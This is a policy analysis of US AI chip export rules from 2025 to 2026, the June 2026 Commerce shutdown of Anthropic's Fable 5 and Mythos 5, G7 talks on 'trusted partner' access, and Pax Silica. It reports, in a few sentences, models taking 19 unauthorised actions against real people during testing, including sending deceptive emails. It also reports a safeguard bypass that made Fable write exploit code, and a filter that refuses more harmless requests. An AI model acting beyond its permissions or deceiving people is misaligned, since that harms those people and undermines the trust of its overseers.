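Companies from listed countries could apply for a broader approval that let them build almost anywhere, as long as they put no more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside the listed countries and no more than 7 percent in any single unlisted country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. This requirement would probably have made little difference at first, since most of the world's AI compute was already there.

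The effect on a 200,000-chip site would have depended heavily on where it was. In Britain or France, a British, French or American owner would have needed only the certificate. An owner from a middle-tier country such as the United Arab Emirates, which is helping to fund a large French campus, would have needed a licence, though BIS would have presumed in favour of granting it. In Warsaw, 200,000 H100s would have been four times Poland's basic quota. A French company with the broader approval could have built there, but to stay within the 7 percent limit it would have had to own nearly 2.9 million comparable chips, and only a hyperscaler could plausibly have owned that many.

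### Eighteen months without enforcement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the framework, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Industry and American partners and allies had protested against the framework, according to Morrison Foerster. The Commerce Department later called it "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

The country list was particularly awkward for the EU because it divided the single market. A German company that sent GPUs to its Polish subsidiary would have moved them from the top tier to the middle one. A data centre in France could have rented a frontier-scale cluster to a Spanish developer but would have needed American permission to rent it to a Polish one. The framework also favoured large American cloud companies. According to Alper and Nellis of Reuters, it was meant to keep much of the building in the United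 States and route most purchases through a handful of American clouds.

The quotas also had a technical weakness, because they were fixed until the end of 2027 while chip production was growing fast. If the capacity added each quarter kept doubling every nine months, it would grow sixteenfold over the three years, but a country that had used up its quota early would have had none left.

Unlike later arrangements, the framework had the merit of publishing its limits and conditions in advance, so a company in Warsaw could look up how many chips it might buy in 2027. BIS also argued that the limits left room to develop any model short of the frontier, which would have covered nearly everything middle-tier companies wanted to do. That argument is reasonable for a bank or hospital, but less so for a country that wants its own model developer like Mistral.

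The framework stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied. It had absorbed a November 2023 requirement for a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Exporters asked whether that requirement remained in force, and a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. During this period, an owner from any allied country could have equipped a 200,000-chip site in Britain or France without a licence, but the British subsidiary of a Chinese company could not.

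### The draft of March 2026

The Commerce Department sent a draft replacement for the Diffusion Rule to other agencies for comment in late February 2026. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would need American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. The draft kept the rule's worldwide reach but no longer largely exempted close allies. How hard it was to get permission would depend mainly on the size of the purchase.

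Purchases of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs would have faced the lightest requirements, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Even these could have needed a licence. Alper and Nellis, who saw the document, reported that a small buyer could qualify for an exemption if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from being clustered with other chips. Such software would make the chips nearly useless for training a large model but would have little effect on a company that runs finished models on separate servers.

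Above that level, companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed their own government to give assurances to the American one. For up to 200,000, American export control officials might also have visited the site. At 200,000 or more, officials were considering requiring the foreign country to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

These terms would have applied even to public research machines. Replacing the 5,448 chips of Isambard-AI in Bristol one for one would have required the British government to give Washington assurances. A 200,000-chip site in Britain or France would have fallen into the top band. At the European Commission's price for a gigafactory, such a site would cost €8–10 billion. If Washington had asked for an equal investment in the United States, that would have been close to all the public money the EU has offered for its seven gigafactories.

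Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the draft could help to stop chips reaching China and make the largest sites more secure. But he thought the licence requirements were too broad, and said their worldwide application raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security. The investment condition supports that concern, since investing in American data centres does not make those in allied countries more secure. So does the administration's decision in December 2025 to let China buy Nvidia's second-most advanced AI chips, though security requirements then held up the shipments. If the administration considers those sales an acceptable risk, it is hard to justify requiring a British university to get a permit on security grounds.

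Part of this criticism can be answered. A country that invests in American data centres gains an interest in American success, and the United States bears costs, including enforcement costs, for a technology that its allies also use. That is an argument for sharing costs, but allies could reasonably expect to negotiate this openly rather than find it in the conditions of a security licence.

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft from review on 13 March, after about two weeks, as Freifeld of Reuters reported that day. An American official said it had always been a draft, and a former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected differing views inside the administration. Eastland (2026), in *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits*, calls the draft the administration's most substantive step until then towards a global chip export strategy. BIS never formally proposed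 it, and no company had to comply with it.

### Deals between governments

While the draft was under discussion, the Commerce Department said it wanted to formalise the approach behind its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both countries had agreed to invest in the United States and received permission to buy chips. The deals continued even though the draft did not advance.

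The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to its announcement of 23 November, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. Operators must meet security requirements for physical and remote access and check who their customers are, and BIS will monitor compliance. The department linked the agreement to a wider economic partnership from May 2025, which includes Qatari investment in the United States and is worth at least $1.2 trillion according to the American government.

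These numbers are ceilings, so Qatar may get fewer chips. The announcement gives no TPP figure or chip model, which makes the size of the concession hard to judge. If QAI bought 100,000 H100s, its share would equal the doubled quota that the Diffusion Rule offered to governments that gave assurances, but the same number of GB300s would provide almost four times as much computing power. Setting aside two-thirds of the chips for American operators continues the Diffusion Rule's preference for American clouds, although the administration had scrapped that rule.

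A British or French site does not currently need a deal like Qatar's. On Qatar's terms, an allowance of 200,000 chips would give about 67,000 to a national company and 133,000 to American-run data centres. British practice is already similar in places. Nscale's site at Loughton will serve Microsoft under an arrangement the two companies reached without a treaty.

Deals let Washington adapt its terms to each country's risks. They also let it ask for as much as the other side can give, and a negotiating government cannot easily find out what its neighbours obtained. A week after the Qatari announcement, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its newest GPUs in Israel by 2030, according to Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). News reports added this figure to Qatar's, although Qatar's is a government's ceiling and Nvidia's is a company's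 plan.

### The rule of November 2026

The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an "interim final" rule, which lets an agency act first and hear comments afterwards (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the text. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

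The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. (The US government had already used other export powers against Anthropic's models.) It also restores the older licence requirements for certain groups of countries and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

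Companies with headquarters in the United States, unlike those from other G7 states, are exempt from the new licences for the five countries if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. If Microsoft and a French cloud company both want to build in Singapore, only the French company needs a licence. Under the Diffusion Rule, an approved French company could have built there within the 7 percent limit. The new rule is more generous to companies from other G7 states at home, but it puts them at a disadvantage to American competitors in some of the fastest-growing markets abroad.

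The other main change concerns remote access, meaning the use of chips in another country over a network. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in a data centre outside China. BIS has now narrowed that gap by controlling the supply of chips to such data centres.

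A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That limit equals about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. A company counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several linked sites. BIS will consider each application on its merits.

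The rule also applies if a data centre later changes whom it serves. A data centre in Manchester that bought its chips for British customers will need a licence when it starts renting a large block to a Chinese company. Centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems are exempt, so a Chinese-owned shop or video app can keep using European data centres to choose what its users see. Above the limit, training a large language model there would need a licence.

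The owner of a 200,000-chip site in Britain or France can buy its chips without a licence as long as neither the owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country. If the site uses GB300s, its chips total 12 billion TPP, and the limit for Chinese and other restricted customers is one-thousandth of that. The operator must check who owns its customers, directly and indirectly. This is manageable for an operator with a dozen large tenants but much harder for a cloud company with thousands of small customers and resellers.

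Governments have a reason to help with these checks. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system among the possible consequences. The warning does not exempt the G7, so if a British government ignored Chinese use of a large data centre, the whole country could in principle lose its licence-free access.

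### Selling abroad and serving Americans first

The United States also promotes exports. An executive order of July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of American companies put together packages of chips, servers, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers. The government supports the packages it selects with finance and diplomacy. The International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, launched the programme on 16 March 2026, three days after the draft chip rule disappeared. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the programme and the draft rule as separate, parallel initiatives. Selected packages must still comply with export controls, including any licence requirements.

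For a G7 government, a full package would save time and might bring cheaper loans. It could also tie every layer, from chips to applications, to one group of suppliers, which is nearly the opposite of the open standards and multiple vendors that France and Germany want. A government that wants to be able to switch suppliers would do better to buy the chips through such a package and choose its software separately, if the sellers allow it.

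Some members of Congress would rather put American customers first. The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill, would have made chipmakers offer their most advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other arms-embargoed countries. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill that October, but Congress left it out of the final law in December.

BIS then adopted a similar idea for China. Under a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, an exporter that wants to sell certain advanced chips to China must show that American customers have enough supply and that the order will not divert factory capacity from chips for the United States. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American users. The Chinese buyer must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

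These measures give American buyers priority over Chinese ones but give allies none. A Canadian company waiting for chips has no right to be served before a Chinese one, and benefits only if the limit on sales to China happens to free some supply. A wider version that applied to exports everywhere would be much worse for the G7. During the chip shortage of early 2026, such a law could have put every European order for new chips behind American ones, without a quota or any accusation of poor security.

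### Five ways to share out chips

These regimes all combine a few basic methods, and the choice of methods determines who bears the risk of a mistake. The table applies each method to the same site.

| Regime | Main method | A 200,000-chip site in Britain or France |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Country list, with quotas and vetted companies outside the top tier | One certificate for an owner from a listed country; a licence for most others, with approval likely |
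| Non-enforcement, May 2025 to November 2026 | Older country groups and the buyer's headquarters | No licence, unless the owner or its parent had its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country |
| Draft of March 2026 (withdrawn) | Size of the purchase | A licence, with government assurances, possible inspections, and investment in the United States or security guarantees |
| Deal on Qatar's terms | Negotiated ceiling | About 67,000 chips for a national company and 133,000 for American operators; no G7 state needs such a deal now |
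| Rule of November 2026 | End use, plus licences for selected countries | No licence to buy; one is necessary before restricted customers get more than 12 million TPP |

A country list is easy to administer and understand. But it gives a careless company in a listed country better access to chips than a careful company elsewhere, and the government that writes the list can reward countries by adding them. The EU's experience shows that country lists work badly for states that share a single market.

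Quotas are the only method here that directly limits how much computing power a country can accumulate. Total processing performance (TPP) is a better unit for them than the number of chips, because buyers cannot get round the limit by choosing more powerful chips. But officials have to guess years ahead how much computing power a country should have. A quota of H100s that looked generous in early 2025 would have filled only a small part of a large data centre by late 2026.

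Vetting companies puts the check closer to the people who control the chips. A well-run Polish operator could have earned access that its country lacked. But the process favours big companies that can afford lawyers and security staff, and most of those are American.

Negotiated deals can handle cases that general rules weren't written for, such as a small, rich state that wants 300,000 chips. The terms of these deals depend on bargaining power as much as on risk. Among the G7, Japan and Germany could use their strong position in chip-making equipment and materials to bargain, whereas Italy or Canada would probably have to offer money, energy or political support.

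Control by end use interferes least with ordinary trade, and for allies it is clearly the best of the five. It fits the security argument closely because it restricts only the customers that Washington worries about. But it relies on operators to know who is really using their machines, and BIS may learn of a breach only after the training run has finished.

For a G7 government, the November rule's light terms matter less than how long they will last. BIS introduced them without prior notice and can tighten them the same way. The agency went through its whole series of rules, drafts and reversals in 22 months. A German data centre takes an estimated 42 months to go from approval to running chips, so a developer that starts today will probably order its processors under a later rule.

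## The June 2026 cut-off of American models and the "trusted partners" talks at Evian

In mid-June 2026, a French or British company could buy American AI chips without a licence, but for almost three weeks it could not use the two newest models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic had closed them to everyone after an order from the US Commerce Department, and more chips in Europe would not have restored access.

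Developers of closed frontier models keep the weights on servers that they or their cloud partners control, so even Germany's JUPITER supercomputer can run only open-weight models and models whose developers agree to hand over a copy.

### From a voluntary framework to a shutdown

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to set up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, would use the tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". The order also required officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The government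 and the developer would choose those partners together.

In the order, trusted partners are organisations that get early access to a model to protect critical infrastructure. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure operators that need better cybersecurity tools, but it does not mention allies. It also says the framework creates no mandatory licensing, but this did not limit the Commerce Department's separate powers over exports, which the department used ten days later.

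Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that search their own systems for security flaws. Before the order, Anthropic had given selected organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in Arab News.

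The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, while its older models kept working.

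The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including some much weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order denied attackers very little. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this finding, but the directive gave no details of the danger that would contradict it.

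The government's general concern was more reasonable than this evidence suggests. Because Fable and Mythos share a model, a bypass that worked for many kinds of attack could have given any subscriber hacking abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted organisations. The administration also believed that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's warning, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

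### Is using a model an export?

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS can send one without publishing a rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which threatened Anthropic with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

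*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation also lets the agency require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis. But it finds no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose, as the letter did.

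It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Fable users receive no such technology, because they never see the weights, the design or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone was not a release.

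The Commerce Department's best answer is probably that access could gradually leak the technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the replies. The Harvard essay replies that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet American rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. That is a good legal analogy, but it may understate the practical risk, since Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers use distillation to extract its models' abilities.

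The directive was also hard to reconcile with BIS's long-standing advice on cloud computing. A bill before Congress would let BIS regulate remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that the agency currently lacks that authority. The November rule on rented chips did not settle the question about models.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the controls had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Commerce Department may therefore cut off allies' access to a model before the State Department or the Pentagon has formally considered the effect on them.

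### The talks at Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the shutdown. At the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries asked Lutnick about a "trusted partners" scheme, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. None of the reports names those countries. Three diplomats described the talks to Reuters, whose report The Star published as *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The scheme would exempt a limited number of partners from the ban on foreigners, and one diplomat said these could be countries or companies.

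The allies argued that better models would help them defend their computer systems against rivals such as China. Lutnick's answer is not public. A White House official said only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was still dealing with the security concerns.

On 17 June the leaders had lunch with a dozen technology executives, including the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Diplomats called the talks on sharing models "delicate and evolving" (The National, 2026). Some of the executives proposed a US-led AI coalition, which Canada supported, but the lunch produced no binding decision, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026).

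The G7 leaders issued nine joint statements, none specifically about AI. The one on economic growth includes a paragraph on frontier models, in which they ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks and opportunities. They also ask the group's cyber experts to share more information, and encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. The statement does not mention trusted partners, access to models or the June directive. The leaders do call on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but in a passage about energy and other commodities.

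Macron went further at his closing press conference, saying that frontier models must be kept from authoritarian regimes but that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies" (transcript in Macron 2026, *G7*). He announced a planned platform on which democracies would set common standards and share what they learn about security, and said that ministers would meet in September to finalise it. The platform he described would not necessarily let anyone use the models. He had also called the American order "strictly nationalist", though he thought it a "good thing" that officials recognised the danger, according to the American radio station WGAU.

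### How the controls ended

Lutnick partly relaxed the directive on 26 June. A new letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an attached Annex A and to their foreign employees. Anthropic described the listed organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were.

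The controls on both Anthropic models ended on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

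Anthropic says it also promised the government earlier access to important new models, and computing capacity for testing them. It trained a filter that blocks the bypass described by Amazon in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Foreign customers faced these extra refusals, though their governments had no part in setting the terms. American organisations regained access to Mythos first, while Anthropic was still discussing access for its foreign partners with Washington.

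### The framework and what allies have obtained since

In early August, the administration finished the framework the June order had called for and presented it to a few companies at the White House, but did not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that nobody outside the process knew who the trusted partners were, or whether foreign governments could qualify.

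Some of the framework's contents have leaked. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that it does not clearly define either condition. Developers submit nearly finished models, which the government holds in high-security environments with detailed access logs. Open-weight models appear to be exempt. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Companies will probably see it that way, since Anthropic had just lost two products for almost three weeks because of a licence requirement.

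*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that by mid-October it was still unclear whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies models before their public release, and says outsiders know very little about it. Neither source identifies any G7 government as a member.

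The EU obtained access separately. In early July, the European Commission said that it could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and hoped to get access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, but membership did not give them access to Mythos.

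On 10 September, the Commission announced that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could use Mythos 5. Access came after five months of negotiations, and the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised access three months earlier, and that by the time it gave access it had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use.

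Britain began in a stronger position because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users were still cut off in June. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies". Anthropic then restricted the institute's access to Mythos 5.1, according to Коммерсантъ's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

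The administration reversed this decision within about two weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that developers could again share models with Britain before release. A request from the White House had been enough to interrupt the British arrangement, the G7's closest example of established trusted-partner access.

| Who received access | To what | When | How it came about |
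|---|---|---|---|
| American organisations on Annex A | Mythos 5, for cyber-defence | From 26 June | Commerce Department exemption |
| Users worldwide | Fable 5 | From 1 July | The Commerce Department lifted its controls |
| ENISA, for the EU | Mythos 5, but not 5.1 | Announced on 10 September | Talks with Anthropic |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | New models before release | Restricted in late September, allowed again by 11 October | Developers share models, and the White House had asked them to stop |

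The G7 still has no scheme for access to American models. As of early December 2026, no G7 government had announced an agreed list of trusted countries or a bilateral treaty on access, and the arrangements with Britain and ENISA do not amount to either.

The group's later talks have been about safety. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an international AI safety organisation with his G7 counterparts (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). Digital ministers met online on 20 October and produced a chair's statement on AI security that mentions a high-level expert group as an option (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). In November, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks linked to China (EconoTimes, *United States Joins Eight Partners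 in AI Safeguard Accord*). The agreement could help build trust between the members, but protecting technology is not the same as sharing models.

### What a scheme would have to settle

The designers of a scheme would first have to decide whether to admit countries or organisations. Admitting countries would be simple to announce but hard to apply. The June directive was based on nationality, so an exemption for France would have left it unclear whether a French engineer in Singapore or an Indian engineer in Paris qualified. Anthropic could not even check whether a user was American. Annex A avoided the problem by naming organisations and including their foreign staff, and a G7 scheme would probably work better if it did the same. Each government could then nominate hospitals, banks and agencies, though Washington would presumably want a veto.

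The two sides also differ on who should qualify as a trusted partner. The June order selects partners for their role in protecting critical infrastructure, and those on the first known list were American. Von der Leyen argued for Europe's inclusion on the grounds that the two sides use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems. Macron would admit democracies, while Merz said that the technology's potential should be available to all countries. Britain and Canada have not published criteria, but Britain can point to its institute's expertise, and Solomon's proposed organisation could eventually check whether members handle models safely.

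Access can mean testing a model before release, using it to find flaws in one's own systems, or using it for ordinary work. Britain's institute can test models before release, and ENISA is at least trying one out to find flaws in its own systems. Von der Leyen asked for much more, saying that European citizens and companies should be able to use the best models. A scheme would also have to cover updates. ENISA received Mythos 5 three months after its release and did not get the newer version. In cyber-defence, such a delay gives attackers with better tools more time.

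Partners would have to accept duties in return. Washington has published none for foreign partners, but its terms for Anthropic suggest that they would include security checks and prompt reporting of misuse. Testers need rules too. Nolan reports that during the British institute's tests in July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet and turned off some of their safeguards. It is now building better network controls, which a scheme could reasonably require of every government that tests models with dangerous abilities.

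The EU would probably resist duties that affect its laws. In July, as the EU and the US were preparing a wider dialogue on technology, a Commission spokesman said that its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Washington could still ask ENISA to keep access logs or vet its staff without asking the EU to change the law.

The hardest question is who could end access and how quickly. Lutnick reserved the right to change the Annex A list "at any time", and the June directive took effect immediately. The US government has a good reason to want this power, because a serious bypass might need a response within hours. But a hospital cannot safely rely on a model that may become unavailable overnight without explanation. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets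 out a transparent and fair process.

No G7 government has publicly proposed a notice period. A workable compromise might allow immediate suspension in an emergency but require written reasons within a few days. It might also let vetted users keep the previous version of a model unless that version had the same fault. This compromise would have changed little in June, because Anthropic's older models stayed available. It would matter more if a future order covered everything a developer sells.

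## The case for an allied bloc, with Washington or without it

Britain and the EU negotiated separately for access to American models in 2026 and got different terms. Supporters of an allied bloc think governments in that position should pool their resources. Washington already leads one such group, Pax Silica, which five of the seven G7 members have joined. Canada, Germany and several other states are also trying to cooperate on compute without the United States.

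### Why allies might pool

Between them, the allies hold nearly every step of the AI supply chain. The main gap is minerals, since China refines most of the world's rare earths.

No single member can pay for all of this. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an essay from the think tank ORF America, Bean writes that even the United States needs its partners' investment and supplies. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, wants each country to contribute the part it does best. He calls this "innovation sovereignty", according to the Italian news site Decode39. For example, Norway might provide minerals and Canada electricity. This would save each country a great deal of money, but a country that relies on its partners for the other parts must be confident that they will deliver in a crisis.

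A bloc could also agree on common rules for data centres, so that members would not undercut each other. If Britain makes data centres check who owns their customers and a neighbouring country does not, some operators will build in the neighbouring country to save the expense, and Britain will come under pressure to relax its checks. Members could negotiate with Washington together as well, so none would have to guess what the others had obtained.

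### What Pax Silica's members have signed

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. The signatories of its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, intend to cooperate on screening investments, countering dumping, protecting sensitive technology and building trusted data centres, in areas from mineral refining to frontier models. The text is short, its main verbs are "encourage", "seek" and "intend", and it contains no budget, deadline or procedure for settling disputes. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* points out that it is a declaration of intent rather than a binding treaty.

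Seven countries signed Pax Silica at its launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January. Norway became the fifteenth signatory on 6 May, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that about ten more, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined around a summit in Washington in late June. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, counted 25 signatories by August in its timeline *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*.

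| G7 member | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | December 2025 | Signed |
| United Kingdom | December 2025 | Signed |
| Japan | December 2025 | Signed |
| Germany | June 2026 | Not a signatory |
| Italy | 31 July 2026 | Not a signatory |
| France | Only through the EU | Not a signatory |
| Canada | Not a signatory; a guest at the launch | Not a signatory |
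| EU (takes part in the G7) | Announced on 25 June 2026 | Not a signatory |

The EU took months to agree. On 27 March, France held up the Commission's mandate to negotiate, but told Brussels reporters that seven other members also wanted clarification and objected to Washington's refusal to negotiate, according to Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026). French officials described the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe. Eastern members wanted guarantees about supplies of AI chips, understandably, since the Diffusion Rule had left Poland and others off its list of trusted countries. The Commission satisfied the governments with assurances about how the initiative would work and their role in it.

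According to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*, supporters of joining argued that Europe cannot make the most advanced chips alone and should shape the rules from inside, while critics feared that Europe would become locked into American technology and export controls. Both sides probably expected too much of the declaration, which binds nobody and so can neither lock Europe in nor give the EU a vote on American policy. Europe is more likely to become locked in through what its governments and companies buy.

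Italy's accession also depended on personal politics. The Star-Telegram reported that Italy's foreign minister called off a signing in Florida after Trump and Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, quarrelled in public. Italy signed a month later in Brindisi and presented its membership as complementing the EU's.

At the June summit, 35 countries and regions also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which governments can sign without joining Pax Silica, as Bahrain did. The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, plan to explore exporting AI technology together, and intend to help companies invest in data centres and "expand access to AI compute". Helberg said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. The statement does little to support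 the argument that a bloc would prevent a race to weaker safeguards, although countries that promise light regulation can still agree on security checks.

Pax Pass, one of the few concrete projects, is a planned customs platform for companies that ship chips, minerals and other AI goods through Panama. Shippers would apply for trusted status in advance. The platform would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, verify each shipment cryptographically and use AI to estimate its risk. Qualifying cargo would clear customs faster. Bean thinks the tracking data could also help officials enforce export controls. The direct benefit to Germany or Italy looks small, since finished AI chips are light and valuable enough to travel by air.

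The newest text is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. According to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026), all seven founding members of Pax Silica signed it, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. That gives the United States nine partners, one more than EconoTimes reported. The ten governments agreed on a definition of sensitive technology that includes software, materials, know-how and production processes whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks.

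The signatories also plan five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. The declaration creates no treaty obligations, bans or tariffs (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). Germany, Italy and the EU had joined Pax Silica months earlier but did not sign. Unless they sign later, a smaller group will settle the details of technology protection without them, which weakens the case for joining Pax Silica to shape the rules.

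### What membership gives a country

Membership of Pax Silica gives no right to chips or models. The signatories promise only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, and they specify no quantity, date or terms. Britain and Japan had been members for six months when the Commerce Department's order cut their citizens off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The EU signed while that order was still in force. A State Department representative told The National that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive".

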